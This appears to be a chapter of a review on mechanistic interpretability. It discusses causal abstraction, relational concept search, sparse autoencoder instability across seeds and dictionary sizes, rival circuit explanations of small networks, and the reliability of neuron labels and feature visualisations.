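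We can call "blegg" the result of a misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it is less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer it. Simpler algorithms may be better at predicting new cases, and a larger system may treat the output as an error and correct it. The second reason would apply to the toy network if it were still being trained with the label "regg". Neither reason comes from the match between the network and the algorithm, so causal abstraction alone can't determine when a model is wrong.

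It also needs a limit on how researchers translate a network into an algorithm. Suppose we replace Shape with a variable called Match, which is true for red cubes and blue eggs. Colour and Match together determine the object, so an algorithm can look up the word from them. If we take Colour from a red cube and keep a blue egg's Match, the algorithm outputs "rube". Flipping both of the network's neurons makes it output "rube" too, and a similar change works for every other swap. So if researchers can re-encode the network however they like, Match qualifies as a variable, even though the last layer seemed to ignore that grouping.

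This isn't possible with rotations alone, because no direction separates the two groups. But researchers disagree about how strict to be. Recent descriptions of DAS, such as the one in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), allow a learned invertible function in place of the rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that lax rules for translation may allow too many claims about representation. They mention small networks with clearly nonlinear representations, but as of 2025 they knew of no one who had shown that a causal variable has a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This somewhat supports starting with rotations, though most researchers have looked only for linear structure.

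### A vehicle to change and inputs to compare

The use view can't replace the other two views, because its experiments rely on both. An intervention has to change some vehicle, such as a neuron, a direction or a set of rotated coordinates. That vehicle doesn't have to stand for one simple concept, and the concept may have other vehicles. So if DAS finds nothing in one layer, the network may still use the concept somewhere else.

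A concept's content must depend partly on how the network sorts inputs. If we swap the colour neuron's value between pictures and the output changes from "blegg" to "regg", we know that the network uses whatever information the neuron carries. That information could be the object's colour or the colour of the incoming light, depending on which pictures set the neuron to +1. We can't distinguish these two possibilities by swapping values among pictures in white light, however many swaps we run.

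In research on the sense of number, evidence that the brain uses a signal has not settled what the signal represents. Pohl and colleagues report that when researchers inactivated number-sensitive cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys, the animals stopped responding to number, which is good evidence that they had been using those cells' activity. But other studies found that activity in this region also depends on the size of the items, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the region represents number or some mixture of number and size.

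One remedy is to include inputs for which the candidate concepts differ. We could run the toy network on a red cube under blue light and copy the colour neuron's value into a run on a blue egg. The copied value is −1, so the output stays "blegg", as we'd expect if the neuron follows the light. But Harding warns that interventions that take their values from other inputs assume that the model represents the source input correctly. Someone who took the copied value to mean "red" would expect "regg", and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the colour neuron. They need to know how the upstream system sorts pictures before they can interpret the effect on the output.

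### Concepts fixed by their relations

Another approach is to identify concepts by how they relate to each other. *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni et al.) suggests listing related concepts and the relations they should satisfy, then looking for features inside the model that satisfy those relations. This resembles a philosophical technique called Ramsification, which defines a theory's new terms as whatever makes the theory as true as possible. If a theory says that electrons have charge and cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" refer to the things that best fit those statements.

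The main example is a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for finding what a language model treats as true. Suppose a feature gives each statement a score, with positive numbers for true and negative numbers for false. The score for a statement should be minus the score for its negation, and both should be far from zero. Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for a feature with these properties and found one that correlated fairly well with the truth. (Consistency of this kind also appears in Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for saying that a model has beliefs.)

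This is attractive because nobody has to label the statements as true or false. A probe trained on human labels can only detect a concept as people apply it, which is a problem if the model has information that people lack or preferences that nobody has written down. Relations could also distinguish concepts that apply to exactly the same inputs, such as "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles".

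This is close to what philosophers call conceptual role semantics, on which a state's content comes from its role within the system. Two concepts can have the same role, which is a familiar difficulty for this view. In the toy network, colour and shape each take two values, every combination occurs, and together they determine the word. If we write down only these relations, we can swap colour and shape without violating any of them, so something outside the relations has to establish which is which. Harding describes Pavlick's proposal to supplement roles with a causal theory of reference. For the toy network, the obvious supplement is to look at which pictures change which neuron.

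Hänni acknowledges similar problems in more realistic cases. To find a model's preferences, one might look for a feature that satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice between lotteries. But ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity satisfies them, even if that quantity has nothing to do with the model's preferences. Burns and colleagues' relations have the same weakness, because any consistent, confident person's opinions would also satisfy them. The hope is that few such alternatives exist among the features a model has learned, so the search still depends on having a good set of candidate vehicles. Apart from work that predated the framework, such as Burns and colleagues', nobody had yet run the experiments Hänni proposed.

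One of those experiments would use a network that predicts how a physical system changes over time. Energy stays constant as the system evolves but differs from one system to another, so one could search for features that behave this way. But electric charge also behaves this way, as does any weighted sum of energy and charge. Hänni asks whether the search would at least find the space of all these sums. Even if it did, this behaviour wouldn't distinguish energy and charge from two of their weighted sums.

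## Whether a network has one correct set of concepts

If two weighted sums of energy and charge fit a network's behaviour as well as energy and charge themselves, it isn't obvious that the network has one pair rather than the other. Many SAE researchers have hoped for a definite answer to questions like this. On the object view, there should be a list of the network's features, and a good enough method should find it.

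Williams and colleagues think the field has largely taken for granted that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They call this the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Life scientists don't look for a single correct way to divide an animal into parts. They may treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide the same system differently for different purposes. Researchers would judge a division of a network by how well it helps them to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best division for controlling a model's outputs might not be the best one for detecting deception.

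### Three descriptions of one layer

Suppose we test the toy network on twenty pictures, five of each kind of object, and small differences between the pictures, such as how furry the object is, shift the activations slightly. There are at least three ways to describe the middle layer:

| Items in the description | A picture of a red cube becomes | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties | "red" and "cube" | Small differences between red cubes |
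| Four kinds of object | "red cube" | What red cubes share with red eggs |
| Twenty pictures | "picture 7" | Anything that two pictures share |

These descriptions lie on a spectrum. At one end, each item is a single memorised case. In the middle, each item is a group of inputs the network handles in much the same way. At the other end, each item is a variable the network computes with.

Both descriptions fit the last layer's arithmetic equally well. The layer computes its scores from colour and shape, which matches the first description. But the score for "rube", colour + shape, is also the dot product of the activation with (1, 1), which is the activation for a typical red cube. The other three scores are dot products with the activations for the other three objects. We can therefore also say that the last layer compares each activation with four stored objects and outputs the word for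 the best match.

The other two descriptions are also useful. If someone has confirmed that the network treats all red cubes alike, they can test one case from each group instead of every picture, as software testers often do. A list of memorised cases may be the best available description when there is no rule to find. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name, so a model that gives the right birthdays for celebrities has presumably memorised them.

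This makes it harder to say what an SAE has found. Its sparsity penalty favors latents for whole objects or even single pictures, so the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses, can determine how specific the latents are.

### Larger dictionaries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that one latent in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. This is a problem for anyone who expects a single correct list of concepts, but a pluralist can say that base64 and digits in base64 are both real categories, just as dogs and greyhounds are.

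In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't divide into smaller ones. Splitting alone doesn't show whether a larger dictionary contains anything new, so they developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. A latent that improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions adds information that SAE lacked, while one that makes them worse duplicates information it already had.

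A duplicate latent does harm because the SAE then adds the same content to its reconstruction twice. Suppose a dictionary for the toy layer has latents for red, blue, cube and egg, and we add one for red cubes. When the input is a red cube, "red" and "cube" already sum to the correct activation, (1, 1). The "red cube" latent adds another (1, 1), so the SAE outputs (2, 2).

The remedy is to swap latents instead of adding them. Leask and colleagues linked latents in the two SAEs whenever the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then swapped each linked group as a whole. In the toy layer, "red cube" has a similarity of 0.71 with both "red" and "cube". Such links join the four properties and the four objects into one group, so we have to swap all the latents at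 once. Afterwards, each object activates one latent instead of two.

Leask and colleagues found that the larger SAEs contained both new latents and duplicates of latents in the smaller SAEs. The new latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Some of the duplicates resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a latent for "red cube" would resemble latents for "red" and "cube". This suggests that the larger SAEs were combining simpler latents.

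One way to investigate these combinations is to train a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents for scientists, Germany and prominent figures, among others.

This shows that one can break the latent down further, but not that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Max Planck was also a prominent German scientist, so those three items alone can't distinguish the two men. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty and dictionary size, so it's unclear why its items should be the final ones. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They think training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to find them, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

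### The same data with a different seed

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary deliberately, but an SAE's training also starts from random weights, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. A model's concepts shouldn't depend on the SAE's seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with different random seeds. Because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least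 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Even these figures may overstate the agreement about concepts, because two latents with a similarity of 0.7 can point about 45 degrees apart. In the toy layer, "red" and "red cube" are similar enough to count as shared.

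Many of the unshared latents are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well the description picks out the texts that activate the latent, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something unrelated. So a researcher who trains one SAE and finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model doesn't represent that concept.

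Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. They recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

### Blaming the SAE instead of the network

A realist, who thinks that a network does have one correct set of features, can accept these results and attribute them to flaws in SAEs. Two poor telescopes might show different moons around a planet, but that wouldn't mean there is no fact about which moons it has.

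Some of the evidence supports this reply. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so the seed can determine which one training reaches. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the standard penalty found that over 90% of latents on GPT-2 were shared. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were converging on the true list.

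Several papers from 2026 propose fixes to the method. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the instability to a standard SAE learning its encoder and decoder separately. It requires each latent's encoder template and decoder direction to have a dot product of exactly 1, which reduces the number of possible solutions.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts from the older mathematics of sparse coding, which guarantees a unique answer under certain conditions. One condition is that the directions in the dictionary are not too similar. If a dictionary for the toy layer contains "red", "cube" and "red cube", there are two ways to write a red cube: as "red" plus "cube", or as "red cube" alone. Whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions is poorly understood. The paper also argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the solutions the theory covers,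 and it redesigns the SAE to address this.

But these guarantees have a limitation that better engineering can't remove: they can show that a method would find the network's list of concepts if it had one of the right kind, but not that such a list exists. As *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains, much of the theory assumes that a particular process generated the data, then derives the conditions under which a method recovers the true factors. One recent result, by Cui and colleagues, requires features to be extremely sparse and no two of their directions to have a positive dot product.

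Stability alone doesn't show that a method has identified a model's concepts either. A method that reported a layer's neurons would give the same answer every time, but in the rotated toy layer neither neuron stands for colour or shape.

A more promising reply for the realist is that the network has a stable structure, which SAEs divide up in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies this possibility. It treats the differences between seeds as different choices of directions within the same low-dimensional subspace. For the toy layer, one SAE might find the four properties and another the four objects. The two SAEs would have no features in common, but their directions would span the same plane.

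*PhysSAE* (2026) reports something similar in networks trained to solve equations from physics. Matched latents from SAEs with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable. *PhysSAE* takes this as evidence that the localisation belongs to the network rather than to any one SAE. However, the two comparisons are not quite alike, because the localisation was stable across networks with different seeds, while the latents varied across SAEs.

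The realist's position is easier to defend if it is limited to subspaces, but it then gives up much of what people wanted from a list of concepts. If the plane is stable but the directions within it are not, there may be no fact about whether the network has "red" and "cube" or "red cube" and "red egg".

Realists can also point to features that recur in separately trained networks. Bricken and colleagues found an early example when they matched the Arabic-script latent, and other researchers have since found corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. A feature that recurs in this way is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE. But how the SAEs were trained also matters. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so they suspect that one study's success in matching latents between neighbouring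 layers depended on the shared seed.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations one by one. They didn't use SAEs, so poor dictionaries can't explain their results. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

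A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. A network that uses the first method has an internal variable for "at least one input is 1", which the second method doesn't need.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can perform its task without the rest. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates.

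One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if we count only values above 1.5 as "on", it computes whether both are. Each interpretation matches the neuron's activations perfectly, and the number of possible interpretations grows as we move through the network.

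They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where interchange interventions would have the effects each algorithm predicts. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on a causal test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network implements or where it implements it.

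Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

The disagreement is probably smaller than some of these numbers suggest. If adding a harmless connection to a circuit gives another valid circuit, the two hardly count as rival theories. A circuit that works in isolation also may not be one the whole network relies on. The two algorithms that both passed the causal test are much harder to dismiss. Language models do far more than compute XOR, and the experiments with several gates suggest that doing more might leave fewer rival explanations. But as Méloux and colleagues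 say, someone would have to show that the problem disappears at larger scales.

The pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend doesn't straightforwardly cover this case. An explanation in terms of neurons is compatible with one in terms of ion channels because they describe different levels. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, and still found explanations that conflict. They suggest that science may sometimes have to accept such conflicts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

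The circuits found in language models also vary a great deal, but this is weaker evidence for pluralism. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a common family of methods that estimate each connection's effect on a model's output, average the estimates over many examples, and keep the most important connections. They found a circuit for each of 100 random resamples of the examples. When they compared two circuits, on average 56% of the connections in at least one of them were in both.

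Changing the method's settings sometimes mattered even more. In a small Llama model, on a task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, two combinations of settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs.

However, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs, so their variety doesn't show that the model has many good descriptions. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, which might come from too few examples or rough approximations, from the lack of a unique answer, which would remain even with unlimited data. A realist can hope that better estimates will converge. This hope doesn't help much with the XOR network, because the researchers could run every circuit and didn't have to estimate which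 ones worked.

### Comparing networks without describing them

Even if several descriptions fit a network equally well, there may still be a fact about whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test for equivalence without writing either interpretation down. In outline, their procedure for comparing networks A and B is:

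1. Make a variant of A by altering parts that don't matter for the task. The variant should still work in the same way as A.
2. Check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. Do the same with a variant of B, and repeat the whole process many times.

If A and B work the same way, B should match A as well as the variant does, so B and the variant should each win about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is then close to 1. It is 0 if the variants always win and 0.1 if they win 95% of the time.

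They tested this on transformers that they had programmed by hand, so they knew how each one worked. Six programs checked whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first and two counted, and there were 100 variants of each program. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

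They then used the task from the Mary and John example, where the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task. It also limits what realists can infer from features that recur across models, because models can behave similarly without using similar mechanisms.

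Sun and Toneva's approach is a middle position between realism and pluralism. Whether two networks work in the same way depends on the level of detail chosen, but not on how anyone describes them. The score of 0.43 illustrates this, since sorting upwards and sorting downwards could count as one interpretation or two, depending on that level.

The test also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter. For the task with Mary and John, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier studies of circuits, so an unreliable circuit could make the comparison unreliable too. Even if two networks did work in the same way, a congruity of 1 wouldn't show whether either has the concept red.

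### Faithfulness to a model

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a position closer to realism. They argue that the structures a network has learned contain an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation, which researchers try to extract, the network's ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the network over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations, so predicting the right output is not enough.

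This definition rules out some descriptions. In the toy network without small differences between pictures, a description in terms of colour and shape correctly predicts an activation of exactly (1, 1) for a red cube. A description that mentions only colour might predict (1, 0), which misses half of the activation's squared length. But the description in terms of four objects also predicts (1, 1), so we can't use faithfulness to choose between properties and objects.

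It also depends on how we measure the match. If we shrink the shape neuron's output to a hundredth of its size and increase its weights in the last layer to compensate, the description that mentions only colour becomes almost perfectly faithful by this measure, although the network still needs the shape to choose the right word.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can interpret a network only at a given precision and with a given way of measuring it, and that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. Anyone who uses an SAE, for example, assumes that features are sparse and linear. So faithfulness can be well defined for a chosen set of inputs and a chosen measure, even if no single explanation is best for every purpose.

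But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique. In an appendix to the preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true, so the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist. They argue that because neural networks also make successful predictions about new data, the networks' representations probably correspond to real things. By the same reasoning, a researcher's explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it accurately predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm that these activations are representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this could also explain the convergence that Huh and colleagues hypothesized in 2024, in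 which networks' representations become more similar as the networks get larger and predict better.

The argument is reasonably good evidence that successful networks represent something real, since a network probably couldn't name new objects correctly without keeping track of something about them. But it doesn't show that only one set of concepts is correct, because rival explanations can be equally successful. Both versions of classical mechanics predict the same motions, and two algorithms passed the same causal test on the XOR network.

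A realist could demand a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal justification for any parts it leaves out. This would presumably eliminate many of their explanations, but it might not leave exactly one.

### Descriptions that make different predictions

Pluralists don't have to accept every description that fits the evidence so far. Two descriptions can fit every tested input but make conflicting predictions about a new one, in which case at least one is wrong.

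Suppose we show the toy network a picture of a red cube and a blue egg, and the earlier layers add together their responses to the two objects. The activation is (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), so all four words tie. The network might output "regg" or "blube", although the picture contains neither a red egg nor a blue cube.

Someone who described the layer by colour and shape could have predicted this, since red cancels blue and cube cancels egg. Someone who described it as four independent detectors, one for each kind of object, would have expected two detectors to respond and the network to output "rube" or "blegg". The list of twenty pictures gives no basis for predicting the output.

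The description in terms of objects was right about all twenty of the original pictures, but it is wrong about the network unless we add that opposite objects have opposite directions, so their detectors cancel out. With this addition, it makes the same predictions as the description in terms of colour and shape for every possible activation, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

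Researchers could test the rival XOR circuits in the same way. The circuits all gave the right answers for inputs close to 0 and 1. If two of them gave different answers for an input of 0.5, at least one would disagree with the full network, and researchers could discard it as an account of how the network handles such inputs. They could still use it for inputs near 0 and 1, just as someone who only shows the toy network one object at a time can safely think of it as having four independent detectors.

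## Whether a label matches what a feature detects

A label can also fit every input someone has checked and fail on others. For example, "Arabic script" can be the wrong label for a latent even if the latent is stable across seeds and the network uses it.

### How researchers label features

People can't feasibly look through the top examples (the inputs that activate a feature most strongly) for tens of thousands of latents, so language models now do much of this work. In a method that Bills and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4 reads text along with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. GPT-4 then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Bills and colleagues published explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

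Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less. In "detection", a language model reads the label and picks out the texts in which the feature activates. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

Vision researchers often start with a list of candidate concepts instead. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write many of these methods as one search:

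ĉ = argmax_{c ∈ C} sim(f, c)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, c(x) is the probability that the image shows the concept (1 or 0 if people have labelled the images), and sim measures how well f and c agree. Network dissection, which compares image regions, is one example.

Feature visualisation doesn't need a dataset, but the viewer has to name what the optimised image shows. With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept before training the probe.

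### Precision and recall

Suppose an image network has a unit that someone has labelled "red", and we run it on 1,000 pictures:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 10 |
| Not red | 60 | 890 |

Most of the pictures that activate the unit are not red, but the ten that activate it most strongly all are, so anyone who looks only at those ten will agree with the label.

Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, here 40/100 = 0.40. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 40/50 = 0.80. The F1 score, a common summary of the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.53 for this unit.

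Precision and recall both depend on how strong an activation must be to count. If we count only activations as strong as the top ten, precision rises to 1, but recall falls to 10/50 = 0.20. The Arabic-script latent's precision also rose, from 81% for all activations to 98% for strong ones.

### Labels that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each result on its own would have looked like good evidence for a different label.

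To find out how common this is, they took the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions, and 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets were random, looked for patterns, which could cover as few as three of the ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. The patterns for neurons covered nearly seven sentences on average. Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

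A clear pattern in a direction's top examples doesn't show that the direction is special. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the farthest sentences in one dataset may have nothing in common with those in another.

The same thing can happen in the toy layer. A red cube has a dot product of 2 with the direction (1, 1), a red egg and a blue cube each have 0, and a blue egg has −2. If we test only cubes, the top pictures are red and the others are blue, so we would label the direction "red". If we test only red objects, we would label it "cube".

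Some patterns in BERT held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. In the novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs they checked had such a trend, but only 7.4% had one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

Automated labels have similar problems. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, among the best in the collection.

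They then tested each explanation in two ways. First, GPT-3.5, another language model, listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence. The neurons activated on 64% of these on average. One neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence. Second, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activate each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that the explanations covered only 50% of them. In the terms above, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

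These explanations could still score over 0.8 because Bills and colleagues calculated the score from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts have only a 0.5% chance of including it, so this label would nearly always get a perfect score. Our "red" unit is wrong on 70 of the 1,000 pictures, but five random pictures would include none of these mistakes about 70% of the time.

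All 300 neurons had explanations with high GPT-4 scores, and among them the correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1. Researchers therefore can't use the score to pick out the best of the high-scoring explanations, though it may still be useful for comparing explanations across a wider range of scores.

Labels in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues had to turn a label into a finite list of strings before they could test it.

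### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation avoids the choice of dataset, but its images can be very unlike anything the network normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to build a unit whose visualisation has nothing to do with its response to photographs. They started with InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors, and took one unit F that responds to feathers and another unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that feature visualisation produces. The new unit in effect computes

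A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another classifier look almost identical without changing its accuracy.

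Most networks don't contain circuits designed to fool researchers, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks. They compared which units visualisations and natural images of the same class activate, and found that the network processes the two largely along different paths. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong as a general claim, because an unnatural image can still show the right pattern. For curve detectors, the visualisations agreed with evidence from photographs, drawn curves and the incoming weights. But their results are a good reason not to trust a visualisation without such evidence.

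Visualisations and top examples also mostly show what increases a unit's activation, so they can miss what lowers it. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units that encode the absence of a concept, which they define as units whose activation falls when the concept is added to an input. A network can encode absence with a positive weight from one concept and a negative weight from another. For example, they found a unit that responds to features of Border Collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

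To measure the effect, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in a classifier's final layer before the output. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and recorded the average activation:

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One that strongly suppresses the unit | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

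The random patches control for the effects of pasting anything into a photograph, which covers part of it and makes it less natural. They had little effect, so the large drops in the first two networks came mostly from the content of the suppressing patches.

Overlooking a model's use of an absence as evidence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it. They used a standard method to stop the classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. But it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and when the patch was next to malignant lesions instead, it identified only 17% of them correctly. Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43%.

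On this definition, though, almost every unit probably encodes the absence of many things, since many additions to an input could slightly lower the unit's activation. A useful label would include only the things that lower it a lot on the inputs someone cares about. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding candidates by looking for inputs that minimise the unit's activation as well as those that maximise it.

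### Latents with hidden exceptions

SAEs are particularly prone to one kind of recall failure. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Latent 6510 had an F1 score of 0.81 for words starting with S, but it didn't activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which activated on variants of "short", also carried the information that the word starts with S.

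Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and show that the sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one concept implies another. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, where f₁ represents "starts with S" and f₂ represents the word "short". A word like "sun" has the activation f₁, while "short" has f₁ + f₂. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, it must activate both to reconstruct "short", which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ.

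But the SAE can use these two latents instead:

- The "starts with S" latent has the encoder template f₁ − f₂. For "sun" its value is (f₁ − f₂)·f₁ = 1, but for "short" it is (f₁ − f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 0.
- The "short" latent has the decoder direction f₁ + f₂, so it can rebuild "short" alone.

Reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty for "short" is now only λ. If decoder directions must have length 1, the penalty falls to 1.41λ, the same reduction as for the "red cube" latent in the toy network.

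An experiment with four made-up features in a 50-dimensional space confirmed that co-occurrence can cause absorption. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. It still partially absorbed the general feature when the specific one appeared without it 5% of the time.

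Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably underestimate how common absorption is, because they count only clear cases, in which the main latents do not fire at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The Arabic-script latent that did not fire on "al-" while another latent did may well be an earlier example.

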